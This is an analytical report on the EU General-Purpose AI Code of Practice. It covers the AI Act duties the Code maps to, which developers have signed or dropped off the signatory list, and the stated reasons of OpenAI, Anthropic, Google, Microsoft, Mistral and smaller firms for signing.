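# Which AI developers signed or refused the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

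## What is the Code, and what does a signature mean?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It accompanies the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which sets out these companies' legal duties in general terms. By signing, a company undertakes to meet those duties using the methods in the Code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another way of meeting them.

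The Act's term for such a company is "provider". The term covers any company that develops a model, or pays another to develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, so a developer in California or Hangzhou becomes a provider as soon as it offers a model there. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models.

### The duties in the AI Act

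The Act has two layers of duties. The first, Article 53, applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the legal text as of 27 July 2026, a provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep that record current, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the opt-outs from text and data mining that a 2019 directive allows rights holders to make. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

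Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or training summary requirements. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its usage. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

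The second layer of duty applies only to systemic-risk models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists this threshold among the parts of the Act that the Commission can change without new legislation.

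Article 55 contains the extra duties, which come on top of those in Article 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on a website run by a non-profit that works on AI risk, has four of them:

- evaluating the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assessing and reducing systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether they come from the development of the model, its sale or its use;
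- recording serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Providers must also notify the Commission of such a model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this duty with the others.

### The three chapters

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code. The work began in July 2024 and went through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rights holders and member states. The Code has three chapters, and a provider may sign some without signing the others, so it matters which duty each chapter covers. The matching below follows the wording of the commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online edition of the text.

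| Chapter | Duty in the AI Act | Models concerned | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53: documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | All general-purpose models, apart from exempt open-source ones | 1 |
| Copyright | Article 53: copyright policy | All general-purpose models | 1 |
| Safety and Security | Article 55: evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Systemic-risk models | 10 |

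The Code has no chapter on the public summary of training content, which the Act requires from providers whether or not they sign the Code. Providers must use a separate template from the AI Office. A missing summary is therefore evidence about a company's compliance with the Act, but only weak evidence about its attitude to the Code.

The first two chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are short. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form on which providers can enter the documentation that the Act requires. In the Copyright chapter, signatories commit to writing a copyright policy, keeping it current and carrying it out. This chapter doesn't change copyright law, so a company could comply with it fully and still lose an infringement case.

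Most of the work is in the Safety and Security chapter. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk, and notifies the AI Office of it. For each model, it then identifies the risks, develops scenarios in which they could cause harm, and analyses them through model evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring after release. It sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, which gives it considerable discretion, and uses them to decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the model. Before the model goes on the market, the signatory must also complete a Model Report for the AI Office that describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks.

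The remaining commitments cover safeguards, responsibilities inside the company, incident reporting and record-keeping. Smaller companies may put less detail in their Model Reports. The cybersecurity commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Article 55 mentions neither a Framework nor a Model Report. The European Commission maintains that the Code neither adds to nor extends the obligations in the Act. That can still be true, because a provider may meet Article 55's standard by another method. But a company that signs accepts many specific procedures that the Act does not prescribe, so the chapter does more than restate the law.

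### A voluntary code and a binding law

Articles 53 and 55 both allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. The Code offers less assurance, since its list of objectives says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could therefore, in principle, find that a signatory had followed the Code but still fallen short of the law, although it has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

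Even this limited effect depended on an official assessment. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

A provider that does not follow the Code (and has no harmonised standard to follow instead) must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. Neither article describes these means. In practice, the Code also seems to be the benchmark for providers that have not signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, interprets the AI Office as now expecting providers to have signed the Code or to satisfy its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December 2026).

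Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies must follow the law whether or not they sign. Signing affects how a company shows that it complies and how much it has to explain.

### Signing, choosing chapters and withdrawing

To sign the Code, a provider fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, should sign the form (European Commission, 2025). Companies that do not yet offer a general-purpose model but may do so in future can also sign.

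Companies that sign the Code "signal their intent to adhere" to it, in the words of the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A signature is a promise about future conduct, not a certificate, and a company does not need to have every measure in place when it signs. The Commission acknowledged that some measures, including cybersecurity, would take time, and said it would treat signatories that had not yet finished as acting in good faith.

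The Commission then publicly lists the signatories that agree to be named, and warns that new names may take a while to appear. A company's absence from the list is therefore good evidence, though not quite proof, that it has not signed.

Providers may sign the Code at any time, according to the Commission's published answers. At least one press report has wrongly stated that existing providers had to sign before 1 August 2025. In the same answers, the Commission wrote "we ask existing providers to sign the code before August 1", because the AI Office wanted to know who intended to follow the Code before the legal duties began to apply on 2 August. A company that missed the August date lost only its place on the first list of signatories.

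Providers may also choose which chapters to sign. The Commission confirmed this on 17 July 2025, a week after it published the Code, according to *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report by the regulatory news service MLex. A provider that leaves out a chapter cannot use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duties that chapter covers. AI developers had asked for this freedom, according to the trade news site PYMNTS, while many in the creative industries feared that signatories would use it to drop the Copyright chapter. On the European Commission's public list, only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done so. It signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to use alternative adequate means to demonstrate compliance on both transparency and copyright.

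A company without a systemic-risk model has no duties under Article 55 and so does not need the Safety and Security chapter, but it may sign that chapter anyway and specify the models to which it will apply the measures. A signatory is a provider that has signed at least one chapter, and a full signatory is one that has signed all three. The public list does not record which smaller providers have signed the Safety and Security chapter, so the list alone does not show whether a smaller provider is a full signatory.

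A signatory may withdraw at any time. It would still have the same duties under the Act but, like any non-signatory, would have to show by other means that it meets them. A signature does not seem to carry over to later versions of the Code. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, signatories will receive the new version and an invitation to sign it.

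### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission publishes the first list of signatories |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties reach models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The date of the first list comes from Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), published the same day. The rest of the timetable follows from the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, which gives the Act's starting dates as amended in 2026, shows that the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025 but the article on fines did not. For twelve months, providers had legal duties but the Commission could not punish breaches. During that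 year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues. The AI Office intends to continue these dialogues.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a provider to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. These powers apply whether or not a provider has signed the Code.

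The last date in the table applies to older models. When the European Commission published the Code, it said the rules would become enforceable after one year for new models and after two for existing ones. The same company can therefore have a model from spring 2025 that is not subject to the rules until August 2027 and another from autumn 2025 that already is. The 2026 amendments gave providers of high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

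### The other code

The EU has a second, similarly named AI code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the content-marking code), which opened for signature in June 2026. It covers Article 50 of the Act, on marking AI output and labelling deepfakes, and businesses that only use generative AI can sign it as well as those that build it. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), including Lufthansa, Getty Images and Meta, although Meta has refused to sign the Code of July 2025.

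## Who has signed, and how has the list changed?

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's public list had 21 names and a note that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, making 22 signatories in total. The Commission publishes little beyond the names, so the models in the table come mainly from AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker of general-purpose models kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The last column is an estimate. Companies that signed after 9 September are not included.

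| Signatory | Home country | What it builds | Systemic-risk model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Studio Delta | Not established | No model found | No sign of one |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | AI for companies and public bodies (Kolibri-1) | No sign of one |
| Almawave | Italy | Language models (Velvet) | No sign of one |
| Amazon | United States | General-purpose models (Nova) | Possible |
| Anthropic | United States | General-purpose models (Claude) | Likely |
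| Black Forest Labs | United States, with a German subsidiary | Image models (FLUX) | No sign of one |
| Bria AI | Israel | Image models (FIBO) | No sign of one |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for business (Command) | Possible |
| Domyn | Italy | Models for regulated industries (Domyn Large) | No sign of one |
| Dweve | Not established | No model found | No sign of one |
| Fastweb | Italy | Telecoms services and a language model (FastwebMIIA) | No sign of one |
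| Google | United States | General-purpose models (Gemini, Gemma) | Likely |
| IBM | United States | Models for business (Granite) | No sign of one |
| LINAGORA | France | Open language models (Lucie, Luciole) | No sign of one |
| Microsoft | United States | General-purpose models (MAI, Phi) | Possible |
| Mistral AI | France | General-purpose models (Mistral Large, Ministral) | Possible |
| Open Hippo | Not established | No model found | No sign of one |
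| OpenAI | United States | General-purpose models (GPT) | Likely |
| Pleias | France | Language models (Pleias 1.0, Baguettotron) | No sign of one |
| ServiceNow | United States | Business software and a language model (Apriel) | No sign of one |
| WRITER | United States | Language models for business (Palmyra) | No sign of one |
| xAI (one chapter) | United States | General-purpose models (Grok) | Likely |

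Ten of the 22 signatories are American, though Black Forest Labs is a doubtful case. In the training summary for its FLUX 3 model, Black Forest Labs (2026) gives a San Francisco address for itself and names a company in Freiburg, Germany, as its authorised representative. Seven signatories come from the EU: three from France, three from Italy and one, Aleph Alpha, from Germany. Canada and Israel have one each. The home countries of the other three are not established. No Chinese developer is on the list.

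The signatories vary in size. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Fastweb are large companies that build models alongside their other businesses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI are well-known AI developers. The remaining twelve are smaller but vary widely. Cohere and WRITER sell to large companies in many countries, while there is almost no public information about AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo.

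### Which signatories have a systemic-risk model?

There is little public evidence on which models count as systemic-risk models, because neither the Commission's list nor AIAL's tracker marks them. When the Code came out, *Amid controversy and pressure, EU code on AI models arrives* (2025), a report by the Italian news agency ANSA, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples. These were ANSA's examples and not a decision by the Commission, but the conduct of xAI and OpenAI supports them. xAI signed the chapter that applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. In July 2026, OpenAI set out how its safety and security work fits the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Anthropic belongs with these three companies because its Claude models compete with the best from OpenAI and Google, and training such a model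 almost certainly takes more than 10^25 operations.

Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral all train their own large models, and one or more of these may be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is less clear whether Cohere has such a model. Cohere's *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025) cites the company's framework for frontier models and its signature of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a 2024 international pledge for developers of the most capable models. A company can sign that pledge without having trained a model above the EU's threshold, so Cohere may have a systemic-risk model, but its signature doesn't confirm this.

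### How many have a general-purpose model at all?

Eighteen of the 21 companies on the main list have at least one model in AIAL's tracker, and so does xAI. (LINAGORA's models appear there under the name OpenLLM France. GENCI's *Lucie-7B*, a page from the French national supercomputing agency, describes OpenLLM-France as a community that LINAGORA leads.)

Fourteen of the 18 companies have published at least one summary of training content. The Act requires these summaries only for general-purpose models, so the fourteen evidently accept that they have such a model. AIAL found no summary from Almawave, IBM, ServiceNow or WRITER and relied on its own preliminary assessment that their models need one. These four companies almost certainly build models, but the models may not legally count as general-purpose.

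AI Studio Delta, Dweve and Open Hippo have no entry in AIAL's tracker. They may still have general-purpose models, since AIAL can only track the summaries it finds and has asked readers to send in any it has missed. Without entries for these three, the safest count is 19 signatories out of 22.

### From 26 names to 21

News reports in August 2025 counted 26 initial signatories, leaving out xAI. On 4 August 2025, the European Commission's page listed 26 names and mentioned xAI in a separate note, so 27 companies had signed at least one chapter.

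| Date of the version | Names, without xAI | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
| April 2026 or earlier | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added; "re-inventa" in place of Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta added; eight names gone |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | No change |

The eight names gone from the list by 1 August 2026 are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. In the European Commission's list of 28, re-inventa appears where Re-AuditIA was listed before. Eight companies have left if Re-AuditIA changed its name to re-inventa, or nine if Re-AuditIA left and re-inventa joined as a separate company.

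Neither the Commission nor any of the companies seems to have explained why the companies are no longer listed. They may have withdrawn from the code, which signatories can do at any time, or they may still be signatories, since the Commission names only those that agree to be named. The names were gone by the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but no source connects the two events.

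None of the companies that left the list has a model in AIAL's tracker. The Commission may have removed them because they were not really providers, but the lack of a known model cannot be the whole explanation. Dweve and Open Hippo have no model in the tracker either, and both have been on the list from the start. AI Studio Delta, which also has none, joined while the others were leaving.

The list has become shorter but covers slightly more of the companies that the Code is meant for, though the reasons for the changes are less clear. No company with a model in the tracker has left the list, and two, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA, have joined it. Of the 26 original names, 16 (62 percent) belong to companies that now have a model in the tracker, compared with 18 of the current 21 (86 percent). It would therefore be misleading to say that signatories are abandoning the Code.

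### What the list leaves out

Some signatories may have chosen not to be named. The number is unknown but probably small, because companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to want their names on the list, and several announced their signatures themselves.

The European Commission also lets potential future providers sign, so a signatory may not have a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or any such model at all.

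The 21 may not all be full signatories. MLex's *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* reported that Aleph Alpha had told the AI Office it would endorse the chapters on transparency and copyright. If it signed only those two, the Commission has listed it in the same way as companies that signed all three. That would make some sense, because a company without a systemic-risk model loses nothing by leaving out the Safety and Security chapter, whereas xAI gave up an easier way to meet duties it does have.

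The Commission doesn't publish the dates of the signatures or the models that each company intends to cover. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure with a list of members, which is the only other public record to compare with the list of signatories.

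AIAL's tracker contains models from 32 providers, of which 19 are on the Commission's list of signatories. The 13 that have not signed include Meta, NVIDIA, Adobe, Midjourney, several Chinese developers, and public and non-profit projects such as the Swiss AI Initiative and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. AIAL does not try to cover every provider, so the true share that have signed could be higher or lower.

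The Code's signatory list is easy to confuse with the content-marking code's because the two overlap. Nine of the companies that the European Commission named as examples of content-marking signatories are also on the Code's list: Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Fastweb, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

### Why the smaller companies signed

Three motives for signing seem likely for a small provider: winning customers' trust, selling to governments, and complying with the AI Act at low cost. Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Domyn, Almawave and WRITER have all published statements that can be used to check these motives, as has ServiceNow, a much larger company with similar customers. These announcements were written partly for customers, so they are better evidence of what a company thinks a signature is worth in the market than of what its managers discussed before signing.

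Customer trust comes up most often. In *WRITER signs on to the EU's Code of Practice*, Reynolds (2025), WRITER's general counsel, presented the signature as part of a mission to give businesses "generative AI they can trust". In *A Signature and a Stance*, Aleph Alpha praised the Code's emphasis on transparency towards firms that build on or modify a model, and called this "a cornerstone of how we build trust with customers and partners".

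ServiceNow was more specific about how signing might help sales. Its customers have to assess risks, prepare for audits and answer their boards' questions about the AI they use. ServiceNow promised them consistent documentation, based on the Code, for this work. This commercial reason is believable, since a bank or an insurer must be able to account for the AI it buys, and a supplier that has already done the paperwork is easier to choose.

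The statements also support the second motive, up to a point. Cohere said its priority was to be a trusted partner to its "commercial and government customers", and connected its work in Europe with governments' plans for "sovereign AI", which a country can run under its own control. Six days after the Commission published the Code, Domyn (2025) named government among its main markets, along with financial services and advanced manufacturing. Aleph Alpha's clearest statement came a year later in *Transparency as One Pillar of Sovereign AI*, where Körner explained why the company had also signed the content-marking code. Körner argued that transparency should be in plain view when a company builds AI "for critical enterprises and public institutions".

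But none of these companies wrote that a public buyer had asked for a signature, or that signing had helped it win a contract. Their statements show that they wanted to look reliable to governments, but not that public procurement rules gave them a reason to sign.

The companies were less direct about ease of compliance. Aleph Alpha addressed it most directly. It welcomed the "legal certainty" that the Code offers, the AI Office's preference for dialogue in enforcement, and the principle that obligations should grow with the size of the provider, since start-ups have limited resources. Domyn had supported simpler procedures for small and medium-sized companies during the drafting, and was pleased that the final text included them. It cited less detailed Model Reports, one person instead of a committee to oversee systemic risk, and help from the AI Office with some measures.

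All of these concessions concern the Safety and Security chapter, so they don't reduce what Domyn has to do unless it has a systemic-risk model or intends to build one. They would also matter if Domyn expected its models to grow or signed the chapter voluntarily, but its announcement mentions neither.

Several companies wrote that they were already doing what the Code asks, which is better evidence that signing added little work. Domyn described the Code's principles as "already embedded" in its approach. ServiceNow wrote that it already kept full documentation of its models, protected copyright and evaluated safety regularly, and that the Code gave it a recognised framework for presenting this work. Aleph Alpha pointed to its model cards (short public descriptions of what a model can do) and its published source code. Almawave (2025) wrote that it was among the first companies in the world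 to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This evidence depends on the companies having described themselves accurately, and none published a figure for what compliance costs with or without the Code.

WRITER gave a slightly different reason for signing. Because governments regulate AI in different ways, it takes what Reynolds called "a global, unified approach to compliance". A company that wants to follow one standard everywhere may find it convenient to adopt a detailed one that a major regulator has already accepted. Reynolds also wrote that compliance does not "start and end with the Code of Practice" and that WRITER expected further guidance from regulators.

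The statements also reveal a fourth motive. Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Domyn had all taken part in drafting the Code, and each mentioned this prominently. Domyn noted that few providers had done so. Cohere and others had urged the drafters to balance precise rules with flexibility, and Cohere wanted discussions to continue after signing, partly to keep competition fair between small and large companies. Having influenced the text, these companies had some stake in its success, and signing kept them involved in discussions about how to apply it. They may also have been more willing to sign because their competitors for European customers were signing, though none of them gave this as a reason.

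Almawave may have signed simply out of general sympathy with EU regulation. In March 2025, four months before the Code was finished, its chief executive, Valeria Sandei, called the EU's rules "a protective structure" within which technology can thrive, according to Almaviva's *Leveraging the best AI models in a context founded on EU culture* (2025). A European company may see rules that bind its American competitors as protection. But Sandei was speaking about EU regulation in general, and Almawave's later notice on the Code does not repeat the argument.

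Black Forest Labs, Pleias and LINAGORA do not seem to have given public reasons for signing. LINAGORA's decision is a little puzzling if it signed because the Code was an easy way to comply. It makes open models, so it may qualify for the open-source exemption and not need the Transparency chapter, and there is no sign that it has a systemic-risk model. In that case, only the Copyright chapter would have made its legal position easier.

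## Why did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral sign?

All five companies announced within three weeks of the Code's publication that they would sign it. Most criticised EU regulation at the same time, so a signature is poor evidence that a company likes the Code or the AI Act. Amazon and IBM were also on the Commission's first list of signatories, but neither seems to have explained its decision publicly.

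| Company | Announcement (2025) | Main reason given | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | By 11 July | None known | Its chief executive had just asked for a two-year delay of the Act |
| OpenAI | 11 July | A framework for complying with the Act, tied to expansion in Europe | Wants simpler rules, especially for start-ups |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Transparency about risks, in line with its own safety policy | Wants the rules to stay flexible |
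| Google | 30 July | Access to good AI tools for Europeans | Slower development, copyright, approvals, trade secrets |
| Microsoft | 31 July | Trust in its models, support for European AI | Wants a simpler Act |

### OpenAI

A day after the Code came out, an OpenAI spokesman told reporters that the company was still examining it, according to Stieffatre, in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. By that evening OpenAI had committed to it. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported that it was the second leading developer to do so, after Mistral.

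OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign if the AI Board approved the current version of the Code. This condition protected the company against a late change to the text. The Board later approved the Code.

OpenAI described the Code as "a framework for AI developers to comply with the EU AI Act" but wrote little else about its contents and far more about business. On the same day, it launched the European part of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure, and noted that EU member states were among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. It had applied to join consortia for the EU's AI Gigafactories, a scheme for large computing centres. It was also bringing ChatGPT to secondary schools in Estonia and offered to help willing governments raise money for start-ups. OpenAI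 said the Code would be "a springboard" for this campaign.

OpenAI did not write that any of these projects depended on its signature. But a company that wants governments as customers and a place in EU-backed data centres has an obvious reason not to begin by quarrelling with the Commission.

OpenAI's statement expressed only mild reservations. The company complained that regulation had too often received too much of the attention in Europe, and it wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for small European companies. It also asked the EU to consider how EU rules affect the supply of energy and training data. The mention of training data is the closest the statement comes to copyright. The word "copyright" does not appear, although OpenAI was about to sign a chapter on it.

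OpenAI also presented the Code as a continuation of its own work. It cited its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy on releasing its most capable models safely, and its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the risks OpenAI has tested for. A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) made much the same case and mentioned many of the same practices. It came out on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The main addition was a Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to explain how its safety and security work fits the Code and other new laws. The company still wanted "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules, and it still left out copyright, describing the Code as a shared framework for transparency, safety and security.

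### Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It praised the Code's contents more than the other four companies did. It wrote that the industry needs transparency rules that hold companies accountable for documenting how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and that the Code "establishes this baseline".

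Anthropic connected this baseline with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it first published in 2023 for handling models as they become more dangerous. It says the Safety and Security Frameworks that the Code requires "build upon" that policy, including its attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If that is right, Anthropic had another reason to sign that it didn't mention, because a company that already carries the burden of such a policy gains when its competitors have to carry it too.

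Anthropic had a reservation about flexibility. It expected good results from the Act and the Code "if thoughtfully implemented", and said it had revised its own policy several times as it learned from experience. One recent revision clarified which attackers its stricter security standard was meant to stop. Anthropic also admitted that the industry was "still developing best practices" for assessing the risks covered by the Code.

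Anthropic has often used this freedom since. Its policy was at version 2.1 in March 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, is version 3.4. Anthropic can't rewrite the Code at will as it can its own policy, which may be why it wanted the AI Office to keep the Code adaptable. In 2026 Anthropic also signed the separate content-marking code and began marking Claude's text and images for users worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026).

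### Google and Microsoft

Google signed despite reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company was signing "with the hope" that the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to secure and first-rate AI tools. He acknowledged that the final text was better than the early drafts, but wrote that Google remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He named three possible causes: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

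Walker did not cite any specific clause, so these objections are hard to test. The objection about approvals is the least clear, because the Code does not require a company to get the AI Office's permission before releasing a model. Any delay would come from the assessments and the paperwork.

The industry was divided on copyright and trade secrets. Stieffatre reported that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, said the copyright section "has worsened" and contained measures outside the Act's remit. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, welcomed the section's reference to the EU's copyright directive and saw improvements in the protection of trade secrets. Both groups were lobbying for their members, but their disagreement suggests that a reasonable reader of the text need not have shared Google's fears.

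Signing was still consistent with these objections, because Walker directed them at the Act as well as the Code, and Google would have had to comply with the Act either way. Signing also let Google keep a say in how the AI Office applied the Code, and Walker promised that the company would be "an active voice" for an approach friendly to innovation. Google does not seem to have published a later account of its decision.

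Microsoft took longer to commit but was friendlier. On 18 July its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the ..." He added that Microsoft wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). Smith predicted the decision before the company had finished reading, perhaps because Microsoft knew enough from the drafts or because it cared more about its relationship with the regulator than about the details.

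On 31 July, a day after Google's announcement, Microsoft confirmed its decision to sign. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CIO Dive (2025), Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, said the company wanted to build trust in its models, support the European AI ecosystem and demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU law". Linde also said the Act was complex and would benefit from simplification. Like Google, Microsoft does not seem to have returned to the subject since.

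### Mistral and the letter asking for a delay

Mistral's decision to sign is the most puzzling of the five. On 3 July, a week before the Code came out, the heads of nearly 50 European companies, including Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, published an open letter asking the Commission to delay the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Mistral then committed to the Code within about a day of its publication, apparently without giving reasons.

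The letter is on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. It now has 58 names, among them the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and several start-up associations. Its signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026, and its duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025. The pause would give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules.

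The signatories had a more specific complaint about general-purpose models. The duties would take effect in a month, but the Code, which was supposed to explain how to meet them, was two months late and still unpublished.

The Commission refused the pause, as the law firm King & Spalding reported, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. The companies had also asked to pause the high-risk rules, and the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed those by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others.

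Mensch's two positions are legally compatible, because the letter was about when the duties should start and the Code is a way of meeting them once they have started. With no pause coming, Mistral had three weeks to decide how to comply, and it could no longer object that the Code was late, because the Code had been published. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), noted that the letter's signatories did not question the need for regulation as such: "their concern is legal certainty". A company that wants legal certainty has good reason to sign a code that the regulator has promised to accept.

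Mistral's support for the letter still partly conflicts with its signing of the Code. The letter also called for simpler rules, and the Code did nothing to simplify the Act. It also seems odd that a company would want two more years to prepare and then commit itself in a day. The letter is probably a poor guide to Mistral's own position, because its text had to suit banks, supermarkets and aircraft makers, most of which had more to fear from the high-risk rules. Mensch could support its general direction without needing every month of the delay. Mistral could also have followed the Code through its drafts, so a day may have been long enough.

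Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs also signed the letter, and his company, like Mistral, had joined the Code by April 2026. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it cited the concerns of 45 European companies, apparently referring to the same letter. But these companies wrote before the Commission had published the final Code, so they cannot have been judging its contents.

Mensch has continued to criticise EU regulation, though Mistral remains on the list of signatories. He complained in a later article, written with the heads of SAP, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens and quoted by The Stack, that more than three years after ChatGPT "Europe is still debating regulation" while others had moved on to using AI.

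### Did the Code require much that was new?

OpenAI and Anthropic both suggested that the Code mostly confirmed what they already did. This is partly true of the Safety and Security chapter, because developers that already had a similar safety document did not have to start from scratch. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, treats the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks as a new name for documents developers already had, such as responsible scaling policies and preparedness frameworks.

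The speaker stressed that every signatory to the chapter must manage four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its framework under the Code, covers all four, but unevenly. For cyberattacks and weapons, OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities, with examples. It does the same for loss of control, though it calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for manipulation and says it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess that risk. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better for this risk than testing it beforehand.

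That may well be correct, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over time. But it means OpenAI had no settled method to bring to the Code for one of the four compulsory risks, and had not finished developing one when it published the framework.

The framework also contains procedures that OpenAI adopted specifically for Europe. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, whose board oversees systemic risk in the EU, is the legal provider of its systemic-risk models there. At least every six months, OpenAI must decide whether the Model Report for its most capable models needs updating. If its yearly review finds that it has not followed the Code, it will draw up a plan to correct this. These are mainly management and record-keeping duties, and they are probably not very expensive for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI also says that its older Preparedness Framework goes beyond the law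 in places. So the Code changed what OpenAI does, but less than it would have changed a company without a safety policy.

The argument from existing practice is much weaker outside the safety chapter. None of the five companies claimed in its announcement that it already did what the Copyright chapter requires, and Google objected to the Code on copyright grounds. Mistral could hardly have signed because it was already open about its data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on what they disclose, recorded that Mistral makes clear that it does not provide information about its training data. This doesn't prove that Mistral kept poor records, and the Transparency chapter doesn't require companies to publish their records.

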